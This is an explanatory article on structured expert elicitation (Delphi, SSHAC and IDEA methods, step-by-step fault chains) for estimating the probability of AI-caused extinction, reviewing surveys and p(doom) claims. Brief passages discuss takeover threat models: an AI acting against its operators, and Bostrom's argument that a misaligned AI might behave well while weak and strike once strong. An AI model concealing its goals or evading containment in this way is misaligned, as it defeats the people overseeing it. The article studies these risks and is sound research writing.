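# Structured multidisciplinary expert elicitation for the probability of AI catastrophe

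## What would make an estimate of AI extinction risk defensible

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts on a quantity that data cannot settle, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. In the simplest form, an analyst asks many people in one field the same question and reports the median answer. In a structured, multidisciplinary elicitation, the analyst splits the question into parts, puts each part to experts on it, tests or trains them, and combines their answers by a rule that outsiders can inspect.

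Published estimates of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for humanity often blur two outcomes that need separate names. Extinction is the end, or near end, of the human population. Global catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which could still leave billions of people alive.

People in the AI industry call a personal estimate of this kind p(doom), with p for probability. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It's hard to know how much they disagree, because some people use the term to mean literal extinction and others use it to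 mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, gives 10% to 20% but also told CNN that anybody who produces such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support these figures and that their scientific appearance gives authority to a wild claim. Her example is a post by Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. A few paragraphs later she gives the deadline as 2030, which changes what the figure means. She is right about the lack of data, but whether that makes the number worthless depends on what a probability is.

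### Probability for an event that can happen only once

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews research on existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a collapse on that scale) and compares two common views of what a probability is. On the frequency view, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. Asteroid impacts have a probability in this sense because geologists can count past ones, but nobody could measure one for extinction by AI. On the subjective, or Bayesian, view, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives AI extinction a 5% probability would be about as surprised by it as by drawing a red ball from an urn where five of the hundred balls are red. Nearly every estimate of AI risk is a probability in this second sense.

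Degrees of belief must still change with evidence, and Bayes' theorem determines by how much. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two people agree that some piece of evidence is three times likelier in a world headed for AI extinction than in one that is not. If one starts at 0.1% and the other at 10%, they end at about 0.3% and 25%. In most sciences, further evidence would bring their estimates closer together. Evidence about extinction is so sparse, as Beard and colleagues point out, that the starting belief (the "prior") has an outsized influence on the result. For this reason, they also want people to set out their reasoning so that others can challenge or update the number.

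The other check on an expert's degrees of belief is calibration. An expert is well calibrated if the statements she rates at 10% turn out true about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If she rates 200 statements at 10% and 60 of them come true, her "10%" really means something like 30%. A well-calibrated expert may still know little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration can still reveal that an expert's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of basic training are enough to calibrate most people, and they found that few of those who had published subjective estimates of existential risk reported doing any.

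Some people do much better than the trained average. The Good Judgement Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and kept score. Some of them were accurate whatever the subject, and they beat both subject experts and professional intelligence analysts. The project called them superforecasters: generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that have resolved. Their success fell off markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead, which is awkward for a subject whose questions run to 2100. (Nobody knows whether that is a limit of theirs or of long-range forecasting in general.)

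Forecasts of extinction cannot be usefully scored against the outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives 5% for extinction by 2100, another gives 20%, and humanity survives. That outcome favours the first forecaster by 0.95 to 0.80, or roughly 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Evidence about the forecasters therefore has to come from other questions, and researchers dispute whether skill on those questions carries over to extinction.

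### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The standard example of a single-field estimate comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the researchers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and kept the description of the survey vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. They got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

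Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three direct questions about extinction, assigned at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
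| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

None of these questions is strictly about extinction. The three direct ones pair it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species, so a respondent who expects people to survive indefinitely under machine control would count that too. Most press coverage left out this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites the headlines of January 2024, all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and raises the suspicion that the survey leaned towards alarm. The evidence for that is mixed. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that participation had skewed the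 results and found no large effect. But they also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so it does matter who replies.

The wording of the question also affected the answers, which should concern anyone who wants to quote the 5%. Respondents asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities on average than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is a subset of the second and so can't be more probable. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is a poor explanation, because the two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, based on the published standard deviations, and the same gap appeared in the 2022 edition (15.7% for the general question against 20.5% for the narrower one). Perhaps mentioning control brings a particular story to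 mind, and people judge that story likelier than the broader category it belongs to, a pattern psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The mean answer to the general question was 9%, which is oddly low. The question assumes that the powerful machines exist and counts extinction as just one example of an extremely bad outcome, so its answers should, if anything, be higher. Respondents had to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, good and bad, which may have left less for any one of them.

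Grace and colleagues describe the extinction answers as mostly consistent, which is true compared with some of their other results. When respondents gave probabilities for set years, they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, but those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. The team also cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included examples of low-probability events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates, so their answers might depend less on wording, but nobody has shown that the effect is small enough to treat an answer of 5% as a 5% probability.

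Even when a question is perfectly worded, the median omits the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority gave such high answers that the mean was three times the median. A minister could plan around either the 5% median or the 16% mean and be using the survey correctly. Respondents may also reach the same estimate for different reasons. One may think loss of control has a 50% chance of happening and that humanity would survive it nine times in ten. Another may give it a 10% chance and expect it to be fatal half the time. Both would answer 5%, but they should want quite different things from a government.

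The respondents also belong to one profession. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these experts in AI research have no known special skill at forecasting and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that will affect what happens.

The survey is three years old, and much about AI has changed since. AI Impacts ran another in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for more recent figures, Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. These preferences don't translate into a probability, since one person can favour a halt at a 1% risk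 while another opposes one at 20%.

### How one review graded the methods

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about existential hazards, covering 13 kinds of hazard from supervolcanoes to pandemics. Of the sources behind these claims, 45% relied at least in part on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. All of the sources on AI did, usually by surveying people and taking the median or average answer.

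They then graded ten families of methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is how far the results help with decisions and with explaining the risk to others. These are the grades for the methods that draw most on human judgement, plus two that model a failure as a set of connected causes:

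| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted averages (by track record or test scores) | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (training, discussion, revision) | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
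| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |

An asterisk marks a grade in which Beard and colleagues had less confidence. "Enhanced solicitation" includes Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. A fault tree traces a failure back to the smaller failures that would produce it, and a Bayesian network does the same while allowing the causes to depend on one another.

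Among methods that rely on asking people, enhanced solicitation ranks best on every criterion except ease of use. Beard and colleagues thought researchers had neglected it. They named AI as a prime candidate because unstructured surveys were prevalent in that field and a more structured way of combining expert opinion would bring rigour to a controversial subject.

The grades deserve some caution because they are themselves informal expert opinion, and the evaluators disagreed on some of them. The low marks for weighted averages are the most contestable. Beard and colleagues acknowledge that weighting experts by their test scores has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but they mark it down because nobody can test experts on unprecedented events.

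Their review also shows that structure need not produce agreement. Several researchers had estimated the chance that experiments on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic by multiplying the probabilities of a short chain of steps, including a laboratory-acquired infection and a failure of biosecurity. Two of the teams used the same chain, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The shared chain did make it possible to find the step at which their calculations diverged, which can't be done with only two conflicting values of p(doom).

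### Six criteria

Whether an estimate is defensible depends on how it was made. Four of the six criteria below are Roger Cooke's principles, whose *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) set out a method for weighting experts by their tested accuracy. The other two matter especially for extinction risk, because no single profession understands every step that could lead to extinction and the experts disagree widely.

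- Scrutability: outsiders can see the questions, the answers, who the experts were and how the analyst combined them, and can reproduce the result.
- Empirical control: the analyst checks the experts' probabilities against some facts, at least on questions whose answers will become known.
- Neutrality: the procedure gives experts a reason to state what they really believe.
- Fairness: the analyst does not mark any expert up or down before seeing how that expert performs.
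- Coverage: for each step on the path to the outcome, the panel includes people who know about that step.
- Honest reporting of disagreement: the analyst publishes the spread of answers and the reasons for it along with any combined figure.

An elicitation can easily lose its neutrality by giving experts a reason to misstate their beliefs. If an analyst announces that she will discard extreme answers, an expert who believes the probability is 60% has a reason to write 30%. Experts' concern for their reputations can have the same effect without any such rule. Beard and colleagues describe an elicitation by David Manheim, who asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they tended to reject the idea. After he discussed with them what such a disease would have to be like, all but one accepted that it was possible, but they still refused to let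 him quote them.

Coverage needs a little arithmetic. Let A be the building of an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, B a loss of control over it or its use as a weapon, and C the death of everyone as a result. Then, for this one path,

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If A is 0.5 and B is 0.2, multiplying them by C gives a risk of 5% when C is 0.5 and 0.05% when C is 0.005. Machine learning researchers know a good deal about A and something about B, but C depends on how pathogens spread, how long cities last without power or food, and what governments do in the meantime. A survey like the one by Grace and colleagues leaves each respondent to assume a value for C without stating it.

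In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, an account of a panel of experts and superforecasters, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of the world's population, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Political scientists and historians of regulation can contribute at least as much to that question as people who train neural networks.

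The AI Impacts survey meets several of these criteria. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, published the full set of questions and explained how they cleaned the data. They promised anonymity and weighted every respondent equally. They reported means and spreads as well as medians, though the headlines left out the means and spreads. The survey falls short on empirical control, since no one tested the respondents before pooling their answers about extinction. However, it also asked when AI would manage 39 specific tasks, and those forecasts can be scored as the dates pass. It fails on coverage by design. A bare p(doom) fails nearly all the criteria. It fails on scrutability because a reader often can't tell which event the number refers to.

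An estimate can meet all six criteria and still be wrong. Suppose a government wants to know the chance that a certain dam will fail within fifty years. It convenes hydrologists, structural engineers, seismologists and geologists, tests them on floods and dams whose histories it knows, gives them strong reasons to be candid, and publishes all their answers. These range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200, and the combined figure is 1 in 1,000. But water is slowly dissolving a bed of gypsum under the eastern end of the dam, which no borehole has hit. Anyone who knew about the gypsum would put the chance nearer 1 in 3. A villager who distrusts concrete has been saying 1 in 3 for years. His figure is much more accurate than the panel's, but he has no good grounds for it. The panel's published reasoning lists sound rock among its assumptions, so if a later borehole hits the gypsum, engineers will know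 which number to change.

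## Choosing the experts and writing the questions for each link

The practice of estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster one step at a time comes largely from nuclear engineering. In 1972 Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took on the job of estimating the likelihood of a major nuclear power plant accident and the damage it would do. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to calculate the probabilities of a huge number of chains of component failures, with the help of data from operating plants, and combine them. Rasmussen's team drew the chains as fault trees, a method that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had already developed.

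The study took three years, cost $3 million and came out in 1975. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the thin data justified. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said the committee had no reason to think the study's risk figures were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

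In 1979, two months after the NRC's rebuke, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Small coolant losses and operator mistakes both played a part, and the study had named both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its account of how reactors fail held up much better than the confidence expressed in its overall risk estimates.

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because they know its parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this doesn't hold for advanced AI, which does many kinds of work in open-ended settings. A chain for AI therefore depends on judgement for the choice of links as well as for their probabilities.

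The NRC's next large study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, handled judgement more openly. It assessed five American plants and split each accident into stages: how often the core would be damaged, whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and what it would do to people outside. Where data ran out, experts answered narrow questions. The appendices include their answers on the pressure at which the containment at the Surry plant in Virginia would fail, and on the fraction of radioactive material that would leave the core. A structural engineer can answer the question about pressure without having an opinion on whether nuclear power is safe.

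*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) set out some principles for expert panels, which critics of earlier work had asked for. Under these principles, the organisers should choose experts for their diversity of opinion, train them to counter known biases, document the whole process clearly and carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

### A chain of five links

In an AI version, the organisers first choose an outcome and a date, here extinction by the end of 2100, and define the outcome by a threshold that observers could in principle check, such as fewer than 5,000 people alive. They then set out the steps that could lead to it and turn each one into a question that assumes the earlier steps have happened. The chain below is an illustration with arbitrary thresholds, and every question covers the period to the end of 2100.

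| Link | Question, given that all earlier links have happened | Fields on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Will someone build an AI system that can finish, without human help, projects that would take fifty specialists a year, in biology and engineering as well as software? | Machine learning, chip manufacturing, economics of research |
| 2. Misuse or misbehaviour | Will such a system cause at least 1,000 deaths in one episode, because somebody used it to do harm or because it acted against its operators' instructions? | AI safety, cybersecurity, biosecurity, terrorism studies, policing |
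| 3. Institutional failure | Will at least one such episode kill 100,000 people before governments and companies can end it? | Public health, emergency management, political science, history of regulation |
| 4. Global harm | Will an episode of that size go on to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years? | Epidemiology, power grids, food supply, nuclear strategy |
| 5. No survivors | Will the human population then fall below 5,000? | Demography, conservation biology, anthropology, agriculture |

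Anyone who wants to estimate the risk of global catastrophe on this path can stop at the fourth link. A future in which people live indefinitely under machine control would count as a "no", although respondents to the AI Impacts survey could count it as a "yes". Organisers who worry about that future need to choose a different end state and draw a different chain.

The wording of each question determines what expertise its panel needs. If the police foil an AI-assisted attack before anyone dies, the chain stops at link 2, so that panel needs someone who knows how often the police manage this. If link 2 asked only whether somebody would attempt an attack, the panel for link 3 would need that knowledge instead. Organisers therefore have to settle the questions before they recruit. The NRC's record of the NUREG-1150 panels describes the work in the same order, starting with the issues, then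 the experts, then the training.

Machine learning researchers dominate only the first panel. They can measure what a system is able to do, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that capability scores are inputs to an estimate of risk and can't stand in for one. The harm also depends on who uses the system, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. (Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a group that also builds step-by-step models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.)

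A single chain covers only one kind of path. This one assumes a distinct episode with a death toll, so it misses a slow decline in which automated companies and governments stop providing what people need. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current risk models might be best read as lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. The organisers can reduce the problem by asking every panel to name paths the chain leaves out, and by drawing further chains for those that several people name, though they will still miss some.

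The outcome that one panel passes to the next can cover very different events. "An episode that has killed 100,000 people" could mean an engineered virus on three continents, a war that automated weapons began, or the collapse of a power grid in winter. An epidemiologist on the fourth panel would give very different answers for the first and the last. NUREG-1150 dealt with a similar problem by sorting the results of each stage into groups, such as types of damage to the plant, and using those as the starting points for the next stage. The third AI panel could likewise describe four or five situations and give a probability for each, and the fourth panel could answer for each separately. The descriptions should include a date, because a catastrophe in 2099, however bad, leaves little time for the last survivors to die before the deadline.

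### Briefing and training

Conditional questions are hard to answer as written. Suppose a demographer on the fifth panel thinks the catastrophe described would have a 2% chance of killing everyone. She also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will ever build such an AI, so she writes 0.2%. The organisers will multiply her answer by the first panel's, which already allows for the chance that nobody builds it. That chance is then counted twice, and the total is ten times too low. The remedy is to present the earlier links in the briefing as settled history ("It is 2071, and the following has happened"), then have an interviewer ask her what she was assuming when she chose her number.

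The final link also requires experts to estimate very small probabilities, and few people have the experience to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. A peer reviewer for the NRC, assessing another of its elicitations, approved of asking experts for ratios to a base case instead. For example, a demographer might estimate how much more likely an engineered pandemic would be to kill everyone than a large nuclear war would. These ratios rank the situations, but someone still has to estimate the probability that nobody would survive the nuclear war, and there is no record of human extinction to base that estimate on.

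The same reviewer praised training on almanac questions, whose answers the organisers can look up. For example, experts might give a range they are 90% sure of for the length of each of twenty rivers, find that half of the true lengths fall outside their ranges, and learn to widen them.

Many AI specialists have already announced a p(doom), which a demographer probably won't have done. A researcher who has told a newspaper 20% may choose answers for the links that multiply out to 20%. Psychologists call this pull towards a number already in mind anchoring. Organisers of earthquake studies guard against it by rescaling early results, so that experts can see which assumptions matter most without seeing how dangerous the site looks. An AI panel could do the same. An expert who answers for only one link also has less chance to steer the total.

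Soon after each interview, the organisers should write up the expert's reasoning and send it to the expert for correction, as the NUREG-1150 staff did. Readers of the final estimate will want these write-ups at least as much as the numbers.

### Evaluators and advocates

Training does not teach a panel what to do when two respected specialists hold incompatible theories. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly even though both had used experts. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which deliberated for four years on how to conduct such studies. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure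 that engineers now call the SSHAC process.

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) give the experts distinct roles. A resource expert presents data impartially, including its flaws. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning. Evaluators listen to both, challenge what they hear, and then build the model used in the calculation. They must not advocate for any theory, even their own, and the team leader must remove anyone who can't comply. An evaluator may switch to the proponent role to argue for a theory, provided everyone present knows. The NRC found this useful because evaluators who switched have been willing to expose weaknesses in their own models, and some have advised against using those models.

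SSHAC evaluators try to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it and its outer limits. An evaluator has to work out what an informed specialist could defend given the evidence, including positions the evaluator herself finds unlikely, whereas an ordinary survey collects what each person believes. If she judges a position indefensible, she leaves it out and explains why in writing. The guidelines forbid giving it a token 1% weight to satisfy its supporters.

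Some disputes in AI research would suit this treatment. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) maps a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two prominent writers on the subject, onto a fault tree with six steps. Bostrom thinks an AI with harmful goals might behave well while it is weak and strike once it is strong. Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because an AI less intelligent than people could not keep up so complicated a lie. This dispute bears on the step at which people try to contain the system. Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI acceptable values and about whether it would improve its values by itself, and each of those disagreements has its own step. In a SSHAC workshop, the two would argue as proponents in front of the evaluators for link 2,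 but would not supply the probability themselves.

The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether evaluators have captured the right range, a weakness that matters more for AI than for earthquakes. Confidence rests on the procedure and on a separate panel of reviewers, who follow the project throughout and sign a letter at the end. The reviewers judge whether the evaluators justified their choices, and need not agree with them. Seismologists share a body of physics and a catalogue of past earthquakes, so they can often agree on what is indefensible. AI researchers have much less shared theory or evidence about systems nobody has built, so evaluators drawn from one camp could reject the other camp's view with a short justification that looks sound. This makes it especially important to balance opinion among the evaluators and to publish whatever they reject.

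Several countries have used SSHAC, including Switzerland, South Africa and Japan, and American reactor operators used it to reassess their sites after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Such wide use is good evidence that regulators find the results defensible, but poor evidence that the probabilities are right, since many concern shaking expected at a site less than once in thousands of years. The process is also expensive. Reviewers for the National Academies expected only major critical facilities to use the full version, and an AI study would need something like it for each contested link.

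### Who gets onto a panel

Nobody is an expert on human extinction by AI the way a cardiologist is an expert on heart attacks. Dividing the path into links partly solves this problem, because some people have spent their careers studying epidemics, blackouts or the collapse of small populations. But the links concern these events in a world with very capable AI. Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates need people who know both a field and AI, and that such people are scarce. SSHAC's division of roles partly addresses this shortage by letting an AI researcher brief the epidemiologists and answer their questions as a resource expert, without giving estimates of how diseases spread.

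The workshop also considered using superforecasters or language models in place of specialists. Superforecasters might do as well on some questions, though participants doubted that this would hold for highly technical ones. Language models prompted to act as experts can be queried repeatedly at little cost, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate well with people's. Their drawback for this subject is that they belong to the class of systems whose danger they would be estimating.

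A larger worry is that the experts who agree to take part will mostly be those who already think the danger is real, since they are the most willing to spend several weeks on AI and the end of humanity. A small panel magnifies the effect. For example, in a group of 100 epidemiologists, 20 might put link 4 at 10% and 80 might put it at 1%. If half of the worried group accept the invitation and only one in ten of the others do, the panel would have ten worried members and eight unworried ones. The median answer would be 10% on the panel, compared with 1% among all 100 epidemiologists. Even if everyone answers honestly, no procedure for combining the panel's answers will reveal this bias.

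Selection can also favour people who are less worried, if the organisers recruit through a professional body whose leaders find the whole topic embarrassing. Some people worry because they have studied the question, while others study it because they were already worried. A survey that finds higher estimates among those who have thought more about AI risk can't show which explanation is right. An elicitation can help distinguish them by recruiting people with no previous interest in the topic and comparing their answers before and after the briefing.

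The link-by-link design reduces the selection problem because invitations to most panels don't need to mention extinction by AI. The organisers can ask an epidemiologist how far a virus with certain properties would spread if hospitals in a dozen countries lost power. They can draw names at random from a list fixed in advance, such as everyone who has published on epidemic modelling in the past five years, pay well enough to attract people with little interest in the topic, and ask those who decline one or two short questions. Only the first two links need recruits who already follow the debate about AI, so the selection problem is worst there. Participants should still learn the full purpose before they answer, since their names or reputations may become attached to it.

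Conflicts of interest are worst at the first two links. Employees of AI companies know the most about what their systems can do, and many own shares. Staff at organisations that campaign about AI risk depend on donors who take the risk seriously. Excluding both groups would remove much of the available knowledge. Under the SSHAC guidelines, a conflict doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The guidelines recommend disclosing conflicts, keeping any one organisation from dominating a team, and having reviewers serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The sponsor may attend workshops but may not join the discussion. The Atomic Energy Commission's part in the Reactor Safety Study suggests that this last rule matters a lot. A sensible arrangement for AI would have company staff and campaigners appear as proponents and resource experts, and draw the evaluators from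 people with less at stake.

### Experts who reject the question

Some well-chosen experts will refuse to answer, as David Manheim's infectious-disease specialists did at first when he asked about a disease that kills a billion people. According to Beard and colleagues, he persuaded most of them by explaining that other natural events can have catastrophic effects and challenging them to give a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then asked what properties a disease would need to kill that many people. They could answer that question, and they agreed fairly well.

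The one specialist who still disagreed now argued that public health services would always respond well enough to prevent such a pandemic. This claim about institutions belongs mainly to link 3 in the chain above, where people who have run vaccination campaigns or studied failed ones could examine it. Before Manheim's questions, a survey would have recorded the same belief as a zero, without the reason for it.

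Manheim's method of helping experts build a scenario can lead them to overestimate its probability. The SSHAC guidelines warn that people overestimate the likelihood of an event when it comes with a good story. The interviewer should therefore spend as long asking how the scenario would fail as helping to build it, record the expert's first answer as well as the last, and accept an answer of zero if the expert gives a reason for it. If experts fear for their reputations and won't let anyone quote them, as Manheim's did, a workable compromise is to follow NUREG-1150, whose appendices print an individual's reasoning in detail and call the person "Expert A".

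AI researchers sometimes reject the later questions for the opposite reason, because they think the answers are obviously close to 100%. They argue that an AI far more capable than all of humanity, with a reason to remove people, would get past any institution and find any survivors, so epidemiologists and demographers have nothing to add. The strength of this objection depends largely on how the condition is worded. The fault tree that Baum and colleagues used includes a step at which the AI gains an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and if link 3 assumed that, institutions would have failed by definition. The first link above assumes much less: a system that can do a year's work for fifty specialists. Whether such a system could overcome every government is a conditional question that a panel can consider. AI researchers can argue that it could, including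 by making the case that the system would grow more capable during the episode, and people who have managed epidemics or supplied armies can say which obstacles would slow down even a brilliant planner. If the panels find the argument convincing and put each of the last three links at 95%, including those links will lower the total by only about a seventh. If they put link 5 at 1%, the researchers will have to explain which of the demographers' reasons is wrong.

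## How Delphi panels revise estimates in rounds

Delphi is the oldest formal method for letting panel members see each other's answers before settling on their own. It comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the exercise showed that the method could bring experts' estimates closer together, but not whether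 it made them more accurate.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the procedure, each meant to correct a problem with committees. Panellists answer anonymously, because the person who talks most in a meeting tends to sway the group, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Between rounds, the organisers send back only a summary of the answers, which cuts out the irrelevant talk that fills most meetings. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so the panel can give an answer even if its members still disagree.

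### One question over three rounds

This hypothetical example uses link 4 of the chain in the previous section, and all its numbers are invented. An engineered respiratory virus has killed 100,000 people, and nine panellists estimate the probability that the episode will go on to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Panellist | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, epidemiologist | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
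| B, epidemiologist | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| C, nuclear strategist | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| D, epidemiologist | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| E, nuclear strategist | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| F, grid engineer | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| G, epidemiologist | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| H, grid engineer | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| I, food-supply economist | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| **Median** | **3%** | **3%** | **5%** |
| **Middle half** | **1–10%** | **1–8%** | **3–8%** |

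In round 1, each panellist works alone from the same briefing. In round 2, each sees her own answer again, along with the group's median (3%) and the range of the middle half of answers (1% to 10%), but no names. She may then revise her answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a rule that anyone outside the middle half must either change or defend her answer.

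Panellists A and I stay outside it. Panellist A writes that people avoid each other once they see their neighbours dying, which slows any respiratory virus. Panellist I writes that lorry drivers and power-station crews would stay at home too, and that most of the deaths would come from hunger. Comparing the two, the organisers realise that A counted only deaths from infection, and that their question never specified which deaths count. Before round 3 they circulate both reasons and specify that deaths from hunger and untreated illness count if the episode caused them.

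The spread shrinks in both revisions. The highest answer is 400 times the lowest in round 1, 60 times in round 2 and 10 times in round 3. But the median doesn't change until round 3. Dalkey points out that everyone can move towards a median without changing it, because it changes only when somebody reaches or crosses it. D does that in round 3 by going from 2% to 4%.

### The IDEA protocol

Misunderstandings like A's are slow to surface when every message goes through an organiser. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", lets the panellists talk to each other. It grew out of the Australian government's need for better judgements about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts first research the question and answer it privately. They then see the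 group's answers, discuss them with a facilitator by email or in person, and give a second private answer. The organisers combine these second answers using a formula. Murray, Barrett and colleagues chose IDEA for their estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

For a quantity, each expert answers four questions. Suppose the panel for link 4 wants to know how many days a large city's food would last after the power fails:

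1. What is the lowest plausible number? (6 days)
2. What is the highest plausible number? (24 days)
3. What is your best guess? (12 days)
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest numbers? (60%)

Experts give the limits first so that they don't anchor on their best guess. Thinking about the extremes also makes them look for evidence on both sides. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the organisers must rescale the ranges before comparing them. To turn this 60% range into an 80% range, they multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 12 − 6 × 80/60 = 4 days and the upper limit becomes 12 + 12 × 80/60 = 28 days. An expert who thinks this misrepresents her view can change her numbers in the second round.

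For most links in a chain, experts estimate the probability of a single event. In these cases IDEA drops its fourth question, which would ask how confident they are in their own probabilities. They give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, accept that the limits may have no strict definition for a one-off event. The limits are mainly useful for making experts think harder about their best estimate.

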